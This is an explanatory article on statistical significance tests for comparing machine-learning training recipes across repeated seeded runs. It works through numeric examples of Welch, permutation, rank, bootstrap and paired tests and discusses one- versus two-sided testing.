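# Significance tests for comparing machine-learning models across repeated training runs

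## Why does the same training recipe give a different score each time?

A significance test for comparing machine-learning models is a statistical procedure for judging whether one way of training a model gives better results than another, or whether luck could explain the difference in their scores. Training includes random steps, so training the same model on the same data twice usually produces two slightly different models with slightly different scores. To compare two training methods, researchers therefore train a model several times with each and test one group of scores against the other. The tests come from general statistics, but in machine learning every additional score requires a whole training run.

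Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method is better than the old one for a program that sorts pictures into ten categories. The program labels 94.4% of the pictures correctly after training with the old method and 94.7% after training with the new one.

A *recipe* is the complete training procedure: the model's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model step by step) and all the settings. The old recipe is the *baseline* for judging the new one. A *training run* carries out a recipe once from start to finish and produces one trained model and one score. The team computes that score on the *test set*, a set of pictures not used in training, and each picture is one *test example*. The team wants to compare the two recipes but has only one run of each.

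Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, used the same recipe a hundred times to train an image-recognition network called ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Its test set has 10,000 pictures, so 0.3 percentage points is 30 pictures. The scores averaged 93.56%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.03 points. The standard deviation of the scores, which is the recipe's *run-to-run spread*, was 0.17 points. If such scores follow a bell curve, two runs will differ by 0.3 points or more about one time in five. For ResNet-56, a smaller network of the same family, the spread was 0.61 points, and a 0.3-point gap between two runs of the same recipe would be routine. The team with 94.4% and 94.7% cannot tell from those two scores whether its spread is small like ResNet-110's or large like ResNet-56's.

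### What changes between two runs

Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, called the *random seed*, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same random choices during training.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a language model with 163 million parameters twice with seed 42, on different machines and more than a month apart, and the two models were identical to the last bit. Changing only the seed lowered the loss on the test set (a measure of prediction error) from 3.692 to 3.673 with one new seed and to 3.654 with another. Both improvements were larger than the 0.014 Thomas had recorded earlier in the project from gradient clipping, a technique that limits the size of single training steps.

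The seed governs several things at once, and one source of variation lies outside its reach. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, go through the main ones:

- Initial weights. The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and before the first step the program fills them with random values. Training improves them in small steps from wherever they start, so a different start leads to a different finished model.
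- Data order. The program shuffles the training examples and works through them in small batches. Each batch pushes the weights a little, and the size and direction of the push depend on where the previous batches left them. The same examples in another order therefore add up to another model.
- Augmentation. Many recipes alter each training picture at random, for instance by cropping it or flipping it left to right, so two runs learn from slightly different pictures.
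- Dropout. At every step the program switches off a random portion of the network's internal signals (10% in Thomas's model), which keeps the network from leaning too heavily on any of them. Each run switches off different ones.
- Low-level arithmetic. Graphics processors split a large sum into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can vary. Because computers round as they go, the total can then differ in its last digits. No seed controls this. In one operation that Summers and Dinneen measured, the output moved by 0.003%. The software library they used has a deterministic mode, at a cost of about 15% in speed.

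Not every recipe has all of these sources of variation. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, point out that for older methods such as logistic regression, the seed hardly matters once the training data are fixed. Some recipes have more. The image generators that Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied in *The FID Lottery* are trained with fresh random noise at every step.

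Training amplifies small differences in the weights, so any change to them, even a rounding difference, can alter the final result. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image network twice with every random choice the same, except that in the second run they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The gap then narrowed, and the runs finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. When they repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied about as much as they did with any of the random elements above. Rounding does not always affect the score much, however. Dufour and colleagues found that it changed the weights of their image generators but hardly changed the scores.

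### A fixed recipe under three seeds

The spread in scores is a fraction of a point on CIFAR-10, but it can be much larger elsewhere. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. When accuracy did not improve, they blamed the data for several weeks and built five more training corpora before they retrained one recipe with only the seed changed.

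The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The recipe kept its original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones, in one pass over about 59,000 Greek examples with written-out reasoning. The seed set the starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the examples. All three runs used the same test of 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The model always output its most likely next word, so answering added no randomness. Seeds 42, 43 and 44 gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7.

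Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare this with the more familiar *sampling error*, which is how much a score would move if the test had contained a different 1,000 questions of the same kind. They put sampling error at ±3.4 points and call the variation from training roughly twice as large. This compares spreads in points, not variances, which are squared. The comparison is also loose. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, one standard deviation of sampling error is about 1.7 points, and the like-for-like ratio is closer to two and a half.

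Either way, the finding led the two researchers to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. The differences they had attributed to better data selection, a better corpus or a changed training schedule were all smaller than 7.7 points.

The measured spread probably doesn't generalize well to other models and recipes, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested only one of each. Two of their three runs landed within 0.2 points of each other, but the third did much worse. Its logic score was 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and it failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions. This looks more like an occasional failed run than regular variation between runs. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that a true standard deviation from 2.3 to 27.7 points would be compatible with their scores.

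Either retraining or the choice of test examples can move the score more. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a fresh draw of 10,000 test pictures would move the score by about 0.25 points (one standard deviation), compared with 0.17 points from retraining. Yuan and Zobel found that retraining had a much larger effect than the test set. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 100 seeds each on three text-classification tasks. In nine of 11 cases, the standard deviation of the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.075. Resampling the test set moved F1 by about 0.015 or less. Other researchers in that field have offered gains of less than 0.02 as evidence of a better method.

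The spread also depends on the metric. The three Greek models that differed by 7.7 points in accuracy all reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A researcher studying length could have used far fewer runs than one studying accuracy.

### From one score to several

For a long time, machine-learning researchers normally reported a single score per method. Coakley and Gundersen recall an early warning about this from Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, who in 2017 reran two leading systems for finding names in text under many random seeds. The systems had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%, but the one with the lower published score performed better across the reruns.

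Conference checklists then changed what authors had to disclose. Authors who fill in the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* confirm that they have reported the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and an average and its variation. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has similar items for results that involve several experiments. According to Coakley and Gundersen, reporting the variation was not standard before such checklists.

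Some papers still report scores without a standard deviation. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 papers on learning from networks of connected items, such as molecules or citations, and compared the scores that different papers gave for the same method. The comparison needed separate rules depending on which results had standard deviations. When neither of two results had one, Ritzert counted any difference between them as significant.

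A standard deviation is of limited use unless the reader knows how many runs it was calculated from, and Ritzert had to assume four where he could not find the number. Coakley and Gundersen say that most studies of the stability of a model's performance use three to ten runs. Yuan and Zobel complain that many recent papers in their field report an average over seeds without any measure of spread, and that some researchers pick the seed that performs best.

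Some papers still report single runs when training is expensive. The checklist in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine-learning research, has a "No" beside the question about error bars and significance because the compute budget was too small to repeat full training runs. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell whether a small gain is real or the result of a lucky run.

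### The words for comparing two groups of scores

Once a team has several scores for each recipe, it needs a way to decide whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. A comparison from the Greek project helps explain the terms involved. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had older runs as well as the three reruns. Six runs, including the three reruns, used only the examples with reasoning and averaged 73.6. Nine others added a second phase of training that mixed in ordinary conversation, and these averaged 66.7.

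The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a researcher tries to reject with a test, usually that two recipes have the same mean score. Here, the null hypothesis is that the second phase does not change the mean score.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a p-value of 0.0008 for the gap between 73.6 and 66.7, so if the second phase had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about eight times in 10,000. People often misread this as the probability that the second phase has no effect. The calculation also assumes that the runs were otherwise interchangeable, which was not quite true because the version of the training data varied too. A stricter comparison within versions gave a p-value of 0.125, but it used very few runs.

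The *significance level* is the cutoff below which a p-value counts as significant, and researchers should choose it before the test. Ritzert uses 5%, or 0.05, so a p-value of 0.0008 is significant and 0.125 is not.

A *false positive* is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If a team randomly split runs of the same recipe into two groups and compared the groups at the 5% level, about one comparison in 20 would be significant, and all of these significant results would be false positives.

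*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. Given a spread of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.3 points, but they did not have the resources for that many.

The *effect size* is how large a difference is, in score units or in multiples of the run-to-run spread. The 6.9-point gap between the two Greek recipes is about 1.6 times the spread of 4.4. On CIFAR-10, the same gap would be about 40 times the spread of ResNet-110.

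A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true difference in a stated share of repetitions, most often 95%. If the team with the ten picture categories trained models with both recipes several times and got a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.7 points, the new recipe might be better by a useful margin or very slightly worse.

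## How does a two-sided test turn repeated runs into a p-value?

The team with scores of 94.4% and 94.7% trains five models with each recipe, using a different seed for every run. Recipe A, the baseline, scores 94.2, 94.5, 94.3, 94.6 and 94.4. Recipe B, the new one, scores 94.6, 94.9, 94.5, 94.8 and 94.7. The averages are again 94.4 and 94.7, so the gap is still 0.30 points, but the team can now compare it with how much each recipe's scores vary.

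### Welch's t-test

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the amount that such a gap typically varies by chance. Student's original version, from 1908, assumes that both groups have the same spread. B. L. Welch dropped that assumption in 1947, which suits machine learning because a new recipe can change the spread as well as the mean. For the ten scores, the calculation goes as follows:

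1. Difference. 94.7 − 94.4 = 0.30.
2. Variance of each recipe. A's scores lie −0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0 from their average, and the squares of these numbers add up to 0.10. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.025, or a standard deviation of about 0.16. B's scores happen to give the same result. (Dividing by five would make the variance too small on average, because the scores lie closer to their own average than to the recipe's true mean.)
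3. Standard error. The average of five runs varies less than a single run, with a variance of 0.025 / 5 = 0.005. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the gap has a variance of 0.010. Its square root, 0.10, is the standard error of the gap.
4. The t-value. 0.30 / 0.10 = 3.0, so the gap is three standard errors wide.
5. The p-value. If the two recipes have the same mean, t will be 3.0 or more with a probability of about 0.0085, and −3.0 or less with the same probability. A two-sided test counts both, so p is about 0.017 (a one-sided test would count only one of them).

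Step 5 needs a table or a program. If the team knew the true spread, it could look up 3.0 on an ordinary bell curve and get a p-value of about 0.003. But it has only an estimate from ten runs, and when that estimate is too low, t comes out too high. Student's t-distribution allows for this by giving more probability to extreme values. How much more depends on the *degrees of freedom* (eight in this example), which measure how much data the estimate of the spread is based on.

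In general, for two recipes with n₁ and n₂ runs, averages x̄₁ and x̄₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formulas are:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

The second formula is the Welch–Satterthwaite equation for the degrees of freedom, ν. In the example, it gives 0.01² / (0.005²/4 + 0.005²/4) = 8. If B's spread were three times A's, ν would be only 4.9, because almost all the uncertainty would then come from B, whose spread is estimated from just five runs.

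The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval. With eight degrees of freedom, 95% of the t-distribution lies between −2.31 and 2.31, so the interval is 0.30 ± 2.31 × 0.10, or about 0.07 to 0.53 points. It excludes zero, as it always does when the p-value from the same test is below 0.05. The interval is also wide, and a true gain of 0.1 points would fit the scores as well as a true gain of 0.5.

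Welch's test assumes that the runs are independent and that each recipe's scores roughly follow a bell curve. The bell-curve assumption is reasonable for a well-trained image classifier. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found that after long training, its errors on different pictures were almost independent. Its score therefore varied like the average of 10,000 biased coin tosses, one for each test picture, and the distribution of such an average is very close to a bell curve. The assumption looks much less safe for the Greek reasoning models, where one of three runs did far worse than the others.

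### The exact permutation test

A permutation test does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. If the choice of recipe makes no difference to the scores, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. The test calculates the gap between the two groups' averages for each of the 252 possible divisions, then counts how many gaps are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

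Here we can count them by hand. Putting the five lowest scores in group A gives the largest possible gap, 0.34. The real division gives 0.30. The scores 94.5 and 94.6 each occur once in each group, so swapping equal scores produces three more divisions with a gap of 0.30. B therefore leads by at least 0.30 in five divisions. Swapping the group labels gives five more in which A leads by at least 0.30, so the p-value is 10 / 252, or about 0.040.

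Both tests are significant at the 5% level, but the permutation test's p-value of 0.040 is more than twice the 0.017 from Welch's test. Much of the difference comes from ties. Eight of the ten divisions have a gap of exactly 0.30, partly because the team rounded its scores to a tenth of a point, and the permutation test counts all eight as "at least as extreme". Counting each tie as half would give a p-value of 0.024. The rest of the difference arises because Welch's test uses the bell curve to calculate how likely more extreme scores are, while the permutation test uses only the ten scores.

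The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two recipes have the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than having the same mean. If B had the same mean as A but a much larger spread, the labels would not be interchangeable, and the false-positive rate could differ from the chosen level. This is usually a small problem when both recipes have the same number of runs. With ten runs per recipe, there are 184,756 ways to divide the scores between them, and programs often use a random sample of these.

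### Ranks and resampling

The *Mann–Whitney test* uses only the order of the scores. It compares each of B's five runs with each of A's, which makes 25 comparisons. B wins 22, ties two and loses one. Counting each tie as half a win, B's total is 23, and the expected total under the null hypothesis is 12.5. Computing the total for each of the same 252 divisions again gives an exact p-value of 0.040.

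Because the Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores, it is insensitive to a single extreme score. Suppose B's best run had scored 96.9 instead of 94.9. B's average lead over A would grow to 0.70 points, but Welch's p-value would rise from 0.017 to about 0.20, because that run would greatly increase the estimated spread. The Mann–Whitney p-value would stay at 0.040. The drawback is that the test doesn't compare means. Describing it as a comparison of medians, as researchers often do, is accurate only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

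The *bootstrap* imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing scores. A program draws five scores at random from A's five, replacing each before the next draw, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. It does the same for B and records the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the recorded differences serves as a confidence interval, and the difference between the models counts as significant if that interval excludes zero.

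For the ten scores, this interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. It is narrower than Welch's interval of 0.07 to 0.53 because samples drawn from five scores vary less, on average, than five new training runs would, and because this simple version of the bootstrap doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) lists the bootstrap as a test for small samples, although simulations had already shown that it performs badly on them.

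### Simulated false-positive rates

The simulations came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) began by comparing two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, which controls a simulated running robot. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in reward ran from 259 to 1,564. Both results were significant, and therefore false positives.

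One false positive proves little, so the three researchers measured the false positive rate. They took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested the groups against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, while the rate for Welch's test was only somewhat above 5%.

They tried more tests and more kinds of data a year later in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). This time they drew scores from a bell curve, a lopsided distribution and a distribution with two peaks, as well as from 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. They lined up the centers of the two distributions so that the null hypothesis was true, applied each test at the 5% level and counted the significant results:

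- The bootstrap gave far too many false positives with fewer than about 40 runs per algorithm, even when both sets of scores came from the same bell curve.
- The Mann–Whitney test was above 10% at every sample size when both distributions had two peaks and one was twice as wide as the other. When one distribution was lopsided and the other was not, its rate was high and rose with the number of runs.
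- Welch's test stayed closest to 5% overall. It reached about 10% in some comparisons with a lopsided distribution, however many runs there were, and was slightly too high for distributions with two peaks when there were fewer than ten runs.

Colas and colleagues recommended Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 0.01 when researchers doubt that the scores follow a bell curve.

They also advised against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per algorithm, but this advice does not apply to the exact test. With two runs per algorithm, their permutation test detected a difference of half a standard deviation in 30% of trials. An exact test at the 5% level could not detect any difference with so few runs, because there are only six ways to assign four scores to two algorithms, two each, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/3. Their program must have calculated something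 else. If two recipes have the same distribution of scores, the exact test at the 5% level gives false positives at most 5% of the time with any number of runs.

### Paired tests

So far, every run has had its own seed, and the order of the scores has meant nothing. Suppose instead that the team had trained both recipes with seeds 1 to 5 and got the same ten scores:

| Seed | Recipe A | Recipe B | Difference |
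|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 0.3 |

A *paired t-test* uses only the last column. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) gives the formula as t = m / (s/√N), where m is the average of the N differences and s is their standard deviation. Here m is 0.30 and s is 0.10, so the standard error is 0.045 and t is 6.7. With five differences, the test has four degrees of freedom, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.003 and the 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.42.

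The result is much stronger than Welch's because the seeds that were good for A were also good for B, and subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common. In general,

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. In the table, the correlation between the two columns is 0.8, and pairing cuts the variance of the average difference to a fifth. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses this as an effective number of runs. If the two recipes have equal spreads, pairing multiplies the number of runs by 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, five pairs are as precise as 25 unpaired runs of each recipe.

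However, the pairs have to come from the design of the experiment. If the team matched A's worst run with B's best, A's second worst with B's second best, and so on, the same ten scores would give a p-value of 0.10. A team with unpaired runs could report anything from a very strong result to a non-significant one, depending on how it matched them.

Pairing also has a disadvantage, because it reduces the degrees of freedom. Five pairs leave four instead of eight, which raises the multiplier in the confidence interval from 2.31 to 2.78. When the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't change the variance, but with five pairs the interval would still be about 20% wider. Sharma's statement that pairing loses no efficiency in this case is therefore true only of the variance. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance too.

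Paired scores have their own permutation test. If the recipes were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign, so the test computes the average difference for every combination of plus and minus signs. Five differences have 32 combinations, and only the observed one and its exact reverse give an average at least 0.30 from zero. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, the lowest this test can reach with five pairs. The paired t-test gives 0.003 on the same data, but only because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution.

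This limit explains a result in Du (2025), *When +1% Is Not Enough*. Du trained small image and text classifiers with three shared seeds per comparison, and counted an improvement as significant only if it passed both a bootstrap test and the sign-flipping test. In one comparison, two changes to a news classifier raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.003, but the sign-flipping test gave 0.24. Du takes this as evidence that Welch's test finds significance too easily and that the paired procedure is a sensible safeguard.

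The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Three differences have eight combinations of signs, so the exact two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.25 (Du's 0.24 comes from sampling the combinations at random). The procedure would therefore have rejected any improvement, however large. There is also no reason to think that Welch's result was a false positive, since the two recipes really were different. Du did compare a recipe with itself, but used the same seeds on both sides, so the scores were identical and the comparisons could not measure either test's false-positive rate.

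### When a shared seed makes two runs comparable

Pairing by seed helps only if the seed has a similar effect on both recipes. Sharma found this in a simulated economy of 100 households where a program learns tax policy. Sharma trained the program with and without the option of a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds. The correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the training goal. In one comparison, the basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

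According to Sharma, the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the program settled into, and adding a basic income only adjusted the policy within that regime. The outcome may depend less on the seed in other kinds of training.

Two recipes can use the same seed and still make different random choices. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but the recipe determines how the program uses them. If recipe B has an extra layer, the program needs more random numbers for the initial weights. If everything draws on a single sequence, the data order and random crops then come from a later part of it and no longer match A's. Using separate seeds for the weights, data order and augmentation solves part of this problem. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, usually doesn't affect the random choices.

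Matching choices may not be enough either, because training amplifies small differences. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Summers and Dinneen, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.26 points when every source of randomness varied. When they fixed every seed and let only the low-level arithmetic of the graphics processor vary, it was still 0.22 points. On these figures, two runs of the same recipe with the same seed would have a correlation of only about 0.3. Runs of two different recipes would probably be less correlated, so sharing a seed would have helped very little.

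A 2026 result on language models was more favorable to comparing runs on a shared seed. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents look for ways to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a target loss in fewer steps. The instructions deliberately left out that retraining with the same seed also changes the loss, but the agents discovered this in 42 of about 100 attempts. Same-seed reruns differed much less than runs with different seeds, so an agent could detect smaller improvements with the same compute by comparing two recipes on a shared seed. Several of the AI models reorganized their preliminary tests around such comparisons.

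The two results may differ because of the length of training. Summers and Dinneen went through their data 500 times, while the language model trained for only about 3,000 steps. When Jordan repeated their experiment of changing one weight by the smallest possible amount, the outcome depended on how long training lasted. Measuring loss instead of accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference, because Summers and Dinneen also recorded the loss, and low-level arithmetic alone made it vary about as much as all the random elements together. A paired test depends on the correlation between two different recipes, and retraining one recipe shows only how much a shared seed could help at best.

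Pairing runs by seed may work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly and trained both with the same data order and random choices. Early in training from scratch, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later on was not. Networks already pre-trained on general data were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied considerably by task. This evidence for pairing is indirect, because they measured how far apart the networks ended up and not whether their scores were correlated.

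Paired runs can also share more than a seed. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how two versions of a language model, one from slightly later in its training, responded to reinforcement learning with random rewards. Normally each version would learn from its own answers, so the training data would differ from the first step even with the same seed. Instead, they saved a set of answers and rewards in advance and trained both versions on it, with identical starting values for the added weights. They repeated this 16 times for each of two sources of answers. The later version gained more on average with both sources, 4.5 points against 0.6 with one and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other, and differences in the answers or rewards could not explain the gap.

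A team that doesn't know whether a shared seed will help should choose its test before it sees the scores. If it shares seeds but uses Welch's test, a positive correlation makes the standard error too large, so the test gives fewer false positives but misses more real improvements. If every run has a different seed, the team can use Welch's test without assuming anything about the correlation.

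## When should the test be two-sided and when one-sided?

Welch's test gave recipe B's lead of 0.30 points a two-sided p-value of about 0.017. A one-sided test for an improvement counts only leads for B, which halves the p-value to about 0.0085. Both results are significant at the 0.05 level. At 0.01, only the one-sided result is significant, because the t-value of 3.0 is above the one-sided threshold of 2.90 but below the two-sided threshold of 3.36. If B had trailed by 0.30 points, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.99.

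The null hypothesis also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses a one-sided test to compare two models, with the null hypothesis that the new model is equally good or worse.

### The arguments for each

Williams recommends a two-sided test because the difference could be in either direction. This reason applies most clearly when neither recipe is new. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares learning algorithms over 50 seeds with a two-sided paired t-test. A one-sided test would have required predicting which algorithm in each pair would do better.

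Another argument for two-sided tests is that researchers may choose the direction after seeing the scores. If two recipes have the same mean score, a one-sided test at the 5% level favors B in 5% of experiments, and the opposite one-sided test favors A in another 5%. A team that first checks which recipe is ahead and then tests in that direction therefore has a false-positive rate of 10%. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST*, a guide for psychologists, warns that readers will be most suspicious of a result that is significant in a one-sided test but would not have been in a two-sided one.

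Lakens (2016) argues for one-sided tests in a blog post, using the example of a lecturer who wants to know whether weekly quizzes improve exam grades. The lecturer will drop the quizzes if they don't help, whether they are useless or harmful. A team choosing between recipes is often in the same position, since it will keep the baseline unless the new recipe is better. At the same significance level and 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 79% as much data as a two-sided test, or roughly 16 runs per recipe instead of 20.

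This argument holds even though the new recipe might be worse, because a one-sided test treats a worse recipe like one that brings no improvement. But researchers often want to know whether a change is harmful. In the Greek project, runs with a second training phase scored 6.9 points lower on average, and a one-sided test for an improvement would have given a p-value close to 1. Lakens answers that researchers can describe such a surprise but need new data to test it.

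The claimed saving in runs is less convincing. As a reader of Lakens's post pointed out, if the quizzes have no effect, a one-sided test at the 5% level leads the lecturer to adopt them 5% of the time. A two-sided test does so only 2.5% of the time, because half of its false positives suggest that quizzes are harmful. The one-sided test needs less data because it accepts useless changes twice as often. At the 2.5% level, it would need as much data as a two-sided test at 5%. A team that acts only on improvements is therefore choosing a significance level when it chooses between the two tests.

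Lakens recommends registering the prediction before the experiment so that the direction can't be chosen after the fact. Colas and colleagues likewise allow a one-sided test only when researchers have a prior expectation about which algorithm is better. When a paper proposes a new recipe, the predicted direction is usually clear. The more realistic danger is that the team will switch to a one-sided test after getting a two-sided p-value of 0.08, so the team should also write down the type of test and the significance level in advance.

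Teams that mainly expect an improvement but also want to detect harm can compromise by dividing the significance level unequally between the two directions. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* describes proposals for doing this. A team could, for example, allow 4% for false claims that B is better and 1% for false claims that it is worse.

### A two-sided test as two directional tests

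Strictly speaking, a significant two-sided result rejects only the hypothesis that the means are equal; it does not establish which is higher. The psychologist Henry Kaiser called this "a sterile way to do business" in 1960 (quoted in McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017, *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter*) and proposed treating the two-sided test as two one-sided tests, each at half the significance level. For the team's ten runs at the 5% level, a t-value above 2.31 means that B is better, one below −2.31 means that A is better, and anything in between leaves the question open. Most researchers already read two-sided tests this way.

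This reading allows a new kind of mistake, declaring the wrong recipe better, which statisticians call a *directional error* or type III error. With Kaiser's procedure at the 5% level, its probability is always below 2.5% and falls quickly as the true difference grows. Suppose the team knew that the standard error of the gap was 0.10 points. If B were truly better by 0.05 points, the test would be significant only about 8% of the time, and in about one in 11 of those cases the team would wrongly declare A better. If B were better by 0.28 points, the test would have 80% power, and the team would wrongly declare A better in about one in a million experiments.

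Under the scheme in Rice and Krakauer's *Three-Decision Methods* (2022), a two-sided test at the 5% level suits someone who considers a directional error 40 times as bad as leaving the question open. With that weighting, a researcher whose standard test has less than about 12% power would do better to ignore the data and make no claim. The risk of a directional error is much higher without any test. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (2021) considers a researcher who takes one observation from each group and declares the higher one the winner. When the true means are almost equal, the researcher is wrong about half the time. The same applies to a team that trains each recipe once and picks the higher score.

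Some researchers would run each directional test at the full level instead of half. Lyle Jones and John Tukey argued in 2000 that two treatments never have exactly the same effect. If so, only one of the two directional claims can be false, and each test can use the full 5%. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, also recommends the full level, arguing that each directional claim depends on only one test. Under his approach, the team would halve its p-value to 0.0085 before claiming that B is better. However, *Sidenote on sidedness*, from the makers of the brain-imaging program AFNI, warns that an uncorrected pair of one-sided tests inflates the false-positive rate.

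The disagreement is about what to count. Each of Rubin's claims has an error rate of at most 5%, but if the recipes are equal, the pair of tests will produce a significant result 10% of the time. Exact equality is possible in machine learning, for instance if a bug prevents a new setting from having any effect. Tiny differences are probably more common, and with them the tests would still produce a significant result in about 10% of experiments. Jones and Tukey would count only the half that favor the worse recipe as errors, although the other half would be of no practical use.

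McDaid and colleagues combine the two approaches by matching the strength of the claim to the strength of the evidence. At the 1% level, the team's t-value of 3.0 leaves the question open under Kaiser's procedure, while under Jones and Tukey's it shows that B is better. Under the combined procedure, the team can claim that B is at least as good as A. The weaker claim doesn't need the stricter cutoff because it would still be true if the recipes were equal. (Tests of equivalence also use two one-sided tests, but to show that a difference is small, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) does for repeated training runs.)

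### A one-sided test with a retrained baseline

Davis and Frank (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Norm Initialization*, used a one-sided test to look for improvements in image classifiers. Batch normalization standardizes a network's internal signals and then multiplies them by a learned scale, which normally starts at 1. Davis and Frank tried lower starting values and made the scale change more slowly during training. For each setting, they trained 15 networks, using seeds 1 to 15, and compared their accuracies with those of the standard version in a paired t-test at the 5% level.

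At the highest learning rate on CIFAR-10, a starting scale of 0.1 raised average accuracy from 89.44% to 90.80%. The standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.20 points, so a two-sided test would also have been significant. But a starting scale of 0.01 gave 85.50%, almost four points below the baseline, and the one-sided test could not show that this was significantly worse.

The same problem affects their results for recognizing car models at a lower learning rate. Two of the three new settings scored 3.3 and 7.7 points below the baseline. Davis and Frank write that the third was "not significantly different" from the baseline, which implies that the other two were. But their stated test looks only for improvements. A two-sided test would have suited the study better, since some of its many settings were likely to hurt performance.

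### Fixed targets and rivals' scores

Davis and Frank retrained their baseline, so their test took its variation into account. Some researchers train only the new recipe and compare its scores with a single number. They use a *one-sample t-test*:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s/√n)

where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the n new scores, and μ₀ is the number they have to beat. The test assumes that μ₀ is exact.

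A one-sided test is correct for a target that someone has set, such as the loss that entrants must reach in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in fast language-model training. Suppose recipe B had to exceed 94.5%. Matching that target and falling short of it would both be failures, so the test is one-sided. B's five scores average 94.7 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so t is 2.83 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.024.

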